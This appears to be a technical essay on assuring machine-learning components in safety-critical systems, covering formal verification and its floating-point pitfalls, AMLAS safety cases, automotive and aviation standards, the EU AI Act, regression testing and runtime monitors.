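Ordinary robustness proofs treat all wrong answers alike. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, observe that reading a stop sign as "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than reading it as "no passing". Their tool, ViTaX, checks one dangerous confusion at a time and identifies pixels that can change without causing it:

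1. The user chooses an image, its correct class and a dangerous alternative.
2. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch from the correct class to the alternative.
3. It selects a group from the top of the ranking and calculates the range of both scores when every pixel in the group can change by up to ε.
4. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for "60 km/h", the group is safe. ViTaX then tries a larger group, and otherwise a smaller one.

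In an example with 16 pixels, the five most sensitive ones can all change without the model predicting "60 km/h", but this is no longer guaranteed if the sixth can change too. Halving the search range at each step keeps the number of calculations small. Wang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and letters, traffic signs and TaxiNet.

This fits safety requirements well, because engineers can use their limited computing time on the confusions that cause hazards. But the guarantee applies only if all other pixels stay the same, and it doesn't rule out a switch to "no passing" or any other class. Losing the guarantee at the sixth pixel also does not prove that the sign can become "60 km/h", because ViTaX compares separate ranges for the two scores, which can overlap even if "stop" scores higher for every individual image. In the hand-worked example, the same problem made it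 seem that the two parts could reach 1 together.

### How rounding and hardware can undo a proof

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic. Real computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. For example, in 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

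Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculation and change their behavior accordingly. Such a network can be safe in exact arithmetic but give wrong answers on one type of hardware. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still be checking a different calculation from the one the vehicle runs.

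An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, but ordinary rounding can still change an answer close to a limit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes efficient ways to find inputs that show two verifiers to be unsound. Reluplex regularly measures its accumulated rounding error and recalculates when the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee soundness.

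The competition had to change its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the counterexample's input had to meet the precondition exactly, and the organisers ran the model on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the stated limits by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool received its points, but the organisers didn't use the result against other tools.

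Engineers can protect a proof against ordinary rounding by adding a margin. If the score calculated on the vehicle's computer can differ from the exact score by up to 0.001, they should prove that the exact score clears its limit by more than 0.001. They also need to verify the final weights after any compression, fix the order of operations where the hardware allows it, and rerun a sample of tests on the vehicle's computer. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as another option because its rounding error has a known bound.

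### Choosing between proof and testing

Proof works best for small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. Collins Aerospace supplied a realistic example for the competition, a set of networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range for given sensor values, and others require it to change in the right direction as the readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Random tests of the same properties would be easier to run, but they could miss a small region of inputs that produces bad outputs.

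When the precondition depends on what an image shows, engineers have to rely on tests. A local robustness proof can add evidence that sensor noise won't change the model's output, but it can't replace testing on images of varied pedestrians. Stefani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in aviation, where formal methods are exact but often don't scale to deep networks, while simulation scales better but becomes resource-intensive if the regulator expects complete coverage.

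Even where a proof is possible, it makes sense to test first. A search finds many counterexamples in seconds, which can save engineers hours of trying to prove a false property. They can then use the verifier on the properties for which the search found no counterexample, and simulate the whole system to check what those properties don't cover.

Rounding a network's inputs can sometimes make it possible to prove a property by testing every input. If VerticalCAS rounded its five inputs to the middle of each bin before passing them to the network, the network could receive only 55 million different inputs. A graphics processor can run a small network of any internal design on all of them. If a property held for every input, it would be proved for the rounded system, provided that the test used the same hardware and arithmetic as the aircraft. The advice would be coarser, because the system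 would treat all altitudes within a 30-foot bin alike. The method does not work for camera images, because even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

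## Assembling the evidence for an assessor and keeping it valid after changes

An assessor can't tell from test results alone which hazard each test addresses or what the developers assumed. A safety case supplies this information in an argument that starts with a claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements at pedestrian crossings", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to the smallest ones. Developers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with separate symbols for claims, reasoning steps, assumptions and evidence, so a claim without evidence is easy to spot.

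### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each stage produces records and one piece of the argument:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers give the component its share of the system-level safety requirements. A backup that doesn't use machine learning, or a person who checks the output, can reduce that share.
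2. **Safety requirements.** They translate the share into measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness. Experts review the limits, or engineers simulate a component that meets them and check that the system stays safe.
3. **Data.** They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. They then collect one set for training and tuning, one for the developers' own tests, and a verification set that the developers never see.
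4. **Learning.** Developers train several models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on the hidden set or prove properties of it. Every safety requirement needs at least one test or proof.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and arrange to monitor the assumptions. They repeat this stage for every update.

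Hawkins and colleagues want testers to try to make the model fail by including rare combinations of conditions in the verification set, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. Testers then have to reweight the results before using them to estimate the failure rate in operation.

AMLAS also assumes that the requirements given to the component in the first stage are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to justify them, so an assessor needs to read it along with the component's safety case.

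### One trace from hazard to claim

The AMLAS guidance uses a detector for people at pedestrian crossings as its running example, and gives requirements for the detector but no test results. The trace below adds a hazard, a system-level requirement and invented results.

| Link | Record | Question for the assessor to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits someone at a crossing | Where do the developers cover people who cross elsewhere? |
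| System-level safety requirement | The car stops before an occupied crossing | At what speeds, and on what road surfaces? |
| Component requirement | From 50 m away, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position | Is 50 m far enough? |
| Model requirements | Accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting people and a position error of at most 5 pixels, in all lighting conditions of the ODD | What do 5 pixels mean in metres? |
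| Data | 600 encounters with pedestrians, 150 in each of four lighting conditions | Are these 600 different encounters, and who labelled them? |
| Test result | 582 of 600 pedestrians found (97%) | Does each lighting condition pass? |
| Claim | The detector is good enough for crossings in the ODD | Which assumptions must hold on the road? |

Whether 50 metres is enough depends on the car's speed. With the delay and deceleration from the earlier braking example, a car at 17 m/s on a wet road needs 44.6 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.3 seconds for perception. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) it needs 57 metres even on a dry road, so the car could not meet the system-level requirement from 50 metres with any detector.

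The pixel limit allows much larger errors in distance than in sideways position. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, a sideways error of 5 pixels is only 25 centimetres. But the pedestrian's feet appear 30 pixels below the horizon, and if the detector places them 5 pixels too high, the system will estimate the distance as 60 metres and the car will brake too late. Engineers should replace this limit with separate limits, in metres, for sideways position and distance.

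Another example in AMLAS requires every box the detector draws to be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that draws no boxes meets this requirement. Expert reviewers in the second stage should catch such a gap before anyone collects data.

In the invented results, the detector finds 149 of 150 people in sunlight, 149 under cloud, 146 under street lighting and 138 (92%) by headlights alone. The requirement covers all lighting conditions, so the claim fails for unlit roads even though the average passes easily.

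The developers can retrain the detector or remove unlit roads from the ODD. If they remove unlit roads, the car has to detect when it is leaving the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues suggest monitoring the light level and returning control to the driver when it gets too dark. At 14 m/s, a car that returns control 50 metres before a crossing gives the driver 3.6 seconds to take over, so the safety case also needs evidence that drivers can respond that quickly.

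### Cars: three standards and a gap between them

Three international standards divide up the hazards of a car with learned components.

| Standard | Hazards covered | Role of tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Show that the system meets each safety requirement, using stricter methods for higher risks |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as designed but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable, using measurable targets for each class of scenario |
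| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Check the AI system on its own and in the vehicle against requirements linked to the data |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, the driver's exposure to it and how well the driver can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "quality management" (QM) if the risk is too low for any level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers often treat a QM rating as permission to skip further safety analysis.

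Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. They rate severity and controllability at 2 out of 3 and exposure at 2 out of 4, which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires further assessment because severity and controllability are both above zero, and its test does not consider exposure.

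This shows that a QM rating doesn't rule out a hazard, but not that the risk is unacceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the limit to continue the example. The QM rating is also sensitive to the exposure estimate, since the same table would give ASIL B if exposure were 4 instead of 2.

The requirements derived for the component show why an assessor should convert limits to the same units. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make at most one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% requirement allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, while the other requirement allows one.

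Even if the component makes only one misclassification in ten hours, the developers need a further argument. At 100 km/h, that is one misclassification per 1,000 kilometres, while the example target for the total risk is one undesired event per million kilometres. The developers would therefore have to show that at most one misclassification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event.

### Aviation: three drafts

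Aviation's rules for learned components are still unfinished.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Proposal, published on 10 November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard from EUROCAE and SAE | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

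EASA wrote the NPA to carry the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second NPA, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, the regulator was still moving towards such requirements. EASA (2026) announced in June that the new concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a person present. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a meeting of the ED-324 working group on 7 December and gives June 2027 as the date for the document on use cases. Developers may therefore have the standard for months before they have worked examples.

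EASA's direction is clear enough for developers to prepare. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises what EASA expects for the model: verification against a formal specification, a numerical bound on how well performance carries over to new data, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole ODD, including its edges. For ODD coverage, Stefani and colleagues point to objectives DM-08 and LM-16, which require applicants to show that the data are representative and that verification is complete in every operational dimension. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into multidimensional boxes, as the coverage method for VerticalCAS does. It leaves the choice of tools and processes to developers, as Werner and colleagues note, so applicants also have to defend their methods.

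EASA (2026) asks for explanations "fit for the safety and operational context". mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the concept paper's opening chapters, describes two kinds of explanation, one that gives pilots the right information at the right moment and one that gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators technical detail. Tests of a network's concepts could contribute to the technical explanation.

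EASA accepts that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". According to mefby, the concept paper therefore treats the ODD as a proxy for traceability. Developers who can't trace an output to a rule show that it occurred within the declared operating conditions. This is a weak substitute, because a pedestrian detector that relies on painted crossings also produces its outputs inside the ODD. Developers still need tests that trace to specific hazards.

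EASA says an AI tool needs its own qualification if an organisation relies on the tool's output for a safety-related activity without independently checking it. This seems to apply to a vision-language model that labels test images, unless people check all its labels.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Device makers often want to retrain a model after its approval. In the United States, they can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

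- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If a change follows the approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission. The plan might let the maker of a retinal screening system retrain it for a new camera, as long as it still finds a stated share of urgent cases in every patient group. Changing the system to detect another disease would probably fall outside the plan. The approach suits requirement-derived tests because developers have to set the pass marks before they see the new model's results.

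The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't count as one. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires testing before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so developers have to derive them from the hazards.

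These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Council gave final approval to a package of amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Some new rules apply from 2 December 2026 (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026), so developers should check the date for each duty in the amended text. For cars and aircraft, the testing duties take effect through the EU's vehicle and aviation rules, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

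### Which tests to repeat

Retraining can introduce new faults, so developers have to repeat tests that the old model passed as well as those it failed. The table shows what retraining and other changes require.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | All component tests, earlier failure conditions, proofs, concept tests and closed-loop tests | Error limits and test data, if the developers haven't trained on the data |
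| Compressed model or new processor | All component tests on the new hardware, response times and proofs | Error limits and test data |
| New camera or camera position | Everything that depends on images, using new recordings | The hazard analysis |
| New tracker, controller or brakes | Simulations of the error limits and closed-loop tests | The model's recorded outputs, which testers score against the new limits |
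| Wider ODD | Simulations and tests for the new conditions and their combinations with old ones | Results for the old conditions |

The table assumes that nothing else has changed. If something has, developers can use traceability links to find the affected evidence. For example, if a new tracker reduces the permitted run of missed detections from 25 frames to 14, developers should be able to follow the links to every test that uses the old pass mark. Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation.

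An update can raise a model's average performance while making it worse for one group. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney failure trained on data that was 93.6% from men. A test set of 1,000 patients with the condition, in the same proportions, would include 64 women. If an updated model detected the condition in 10% fewer of the women and 1% more of the men, its average detection rate would still rise.

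To detect this, testers should run the old and new models on the same cases and count how many change from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. The next example uses invented results for 5,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 use wheelchairs.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians missed | 150 of 5,000 | 110 of 5,000 |
| Recall for all pedestrians | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Wheelchair users missed | 6 of 200 | 18 of 200 |
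| Recall for wheelchair users | 97.0% | 91.0% |

The new model misses 14 wheelchair users whom the old one detected, and detects 2 whom the old one missed. If the models were equally good on this slice, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to be a new miss or a new detection, and the probability of at least 14 new misses would be 0.2% (137/65,536). Testers who check 20 slices can divide the usual 5% threshold by 20 to get 0.25%, and this result is still just below that limit.

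A small slice can get worse without a statistically significant result. If two of 20 wheelchair users go from found to missed, the same calculation gives 25%. The developers should then look at both images and collect more, because two new misses may be the first sign of a real fault. The new model must also meet the slice's original pass mark, because a series of small losses, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large one.

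### Checking the assumptions on the road

A test result applies to the conditions testers assumed, and those conditions can change without an update to the model. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to monitor the model's inputs, outputs and internal states, along with the main assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

The simplest check is to count how often each condition occurs. In the earlier slice example, the weighted miss rate was 1.1%, assuming that 2% of encounters happened at night in rain. If a fleet's records show 6%, with correspondingly fewer dry daytime encounters, the miss rate rises to 1.5%. Engineers can recalculate this rate without testing the model again.

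Counting missed pedestrians is harder because nobody labels the images while the car drives. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, engineers can look back through the recording and count the earlier misses. They can also compare the camera's detections with the lidar's. Neither method counts a pedestrian whom both sensors missed the whole time.

Monitors that check individual outputs vary widely in how many errors they catch. The table gives results from systems described earlier. The TaxiNet percentages are calculated from the published accuracy before and after the guard rejected images.

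| Monitor | Errors caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet's guard, position | 25% of wrong outputs | Rejected 13% of correct outputs |
| TaxiNet's guard, heading | 34% of wrong outputs | Rejected 11% of correct outputs |
| SMIRK's safety cage | 93% of false positives within 80 m | Missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972 |
| Body-part rule for EfficientDet | At least 98% of images with a large miss | Up to 40% of alarms were false |

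TaxiNet's guard checks for signs of large errors, so it may catch a larger share of the dangerous ones than these percentages suggest. If the percentages are taken at face value, a monitor that catches 25% of errors would justify raising the permitted error rate by only a third, because it misses the other 75%. To justify a tenfold increase, a monitor would have to catch 90% of the hazardous errors early enough for the system to respond. Developers therefore have to test a monitor against its own requirement, in each slice and in closed loop.

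The interval between checks also matters. Abbaspour and colleagues require the hands-off system to check its calibration every 10 minutes. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 17 kilometres in that time. A second monitor raises an alarm if the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. A steady drift of 2 metres every 30 seconds wouldn't trigger it, but would reach 40 metres by the next calibration check. That could be enough for the system to locate the car on a motorway when it is actually on a road beside it, which is the hazard the monitors are meant to prevent.

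### Can process evidence replace measured performance?

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) argue that requirement-based testing can't establish the safety of an AI system in a complex environment, because developers can't fully specify the operating conditions and a cautious test would need an impractical number of samples. For a driverless regional train, they propose listing the known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels or poor robustness, and showing that developers have dealt with each one.

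They break each weakness down into requirements with a yes-or-no answer. Some depend on measurements, such as how closely the track the model marks in an image overlaps the real one. Others depend on judgement. To guard against poor design choices, one requirement is that at least *n* independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for the choices, with *n* set according to the risk.

The objection to testing is convincing for a limit such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, but not for every requirement on a component. Testers can check a recall of 0.93 in four lighting conditions with a few hundred encounters. Expert approval can't provide that figure, however large *n* is, and experts with similar training may overlook the same fault. The list of weaknesses may also be incomplete.

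Performance measurements need process evidence to support them. A recall of 97% means little if the developers trained on the test images or the annotators missed the same pedestrians as the model. Only records of who handled the data and how people labelled it can rule out either problem. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for a component can create false confidence when its effect on the whole system is unclear.

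*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) treats process controls and tests as complementary. But several of the robustness tests it lists check only whether developers have done something, such as exposing the system to extreme loads. A system that failed its stress test could satisfy that check, so an assessor also needs the test's pass mark and result.

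Performance evidence can also reduce how much process evidence is required. According to mefby, EASA's draft would lower the required assurance level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer, except where a failure could be catastrophic. Developers would have to measure that benefit in each important condition, since a system that prevents many accidents by day could still cause more accidents at night.

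A sensible rule for assessors is to reject any claim about performance in untested conditions, and any test score without records showing that the developers had not seen the test data. When a failure rate is too low to measure, the developers have to combine component tests with evidence about redundancy, monitoring and their development process, and state which parts of the argument depend on judgement.
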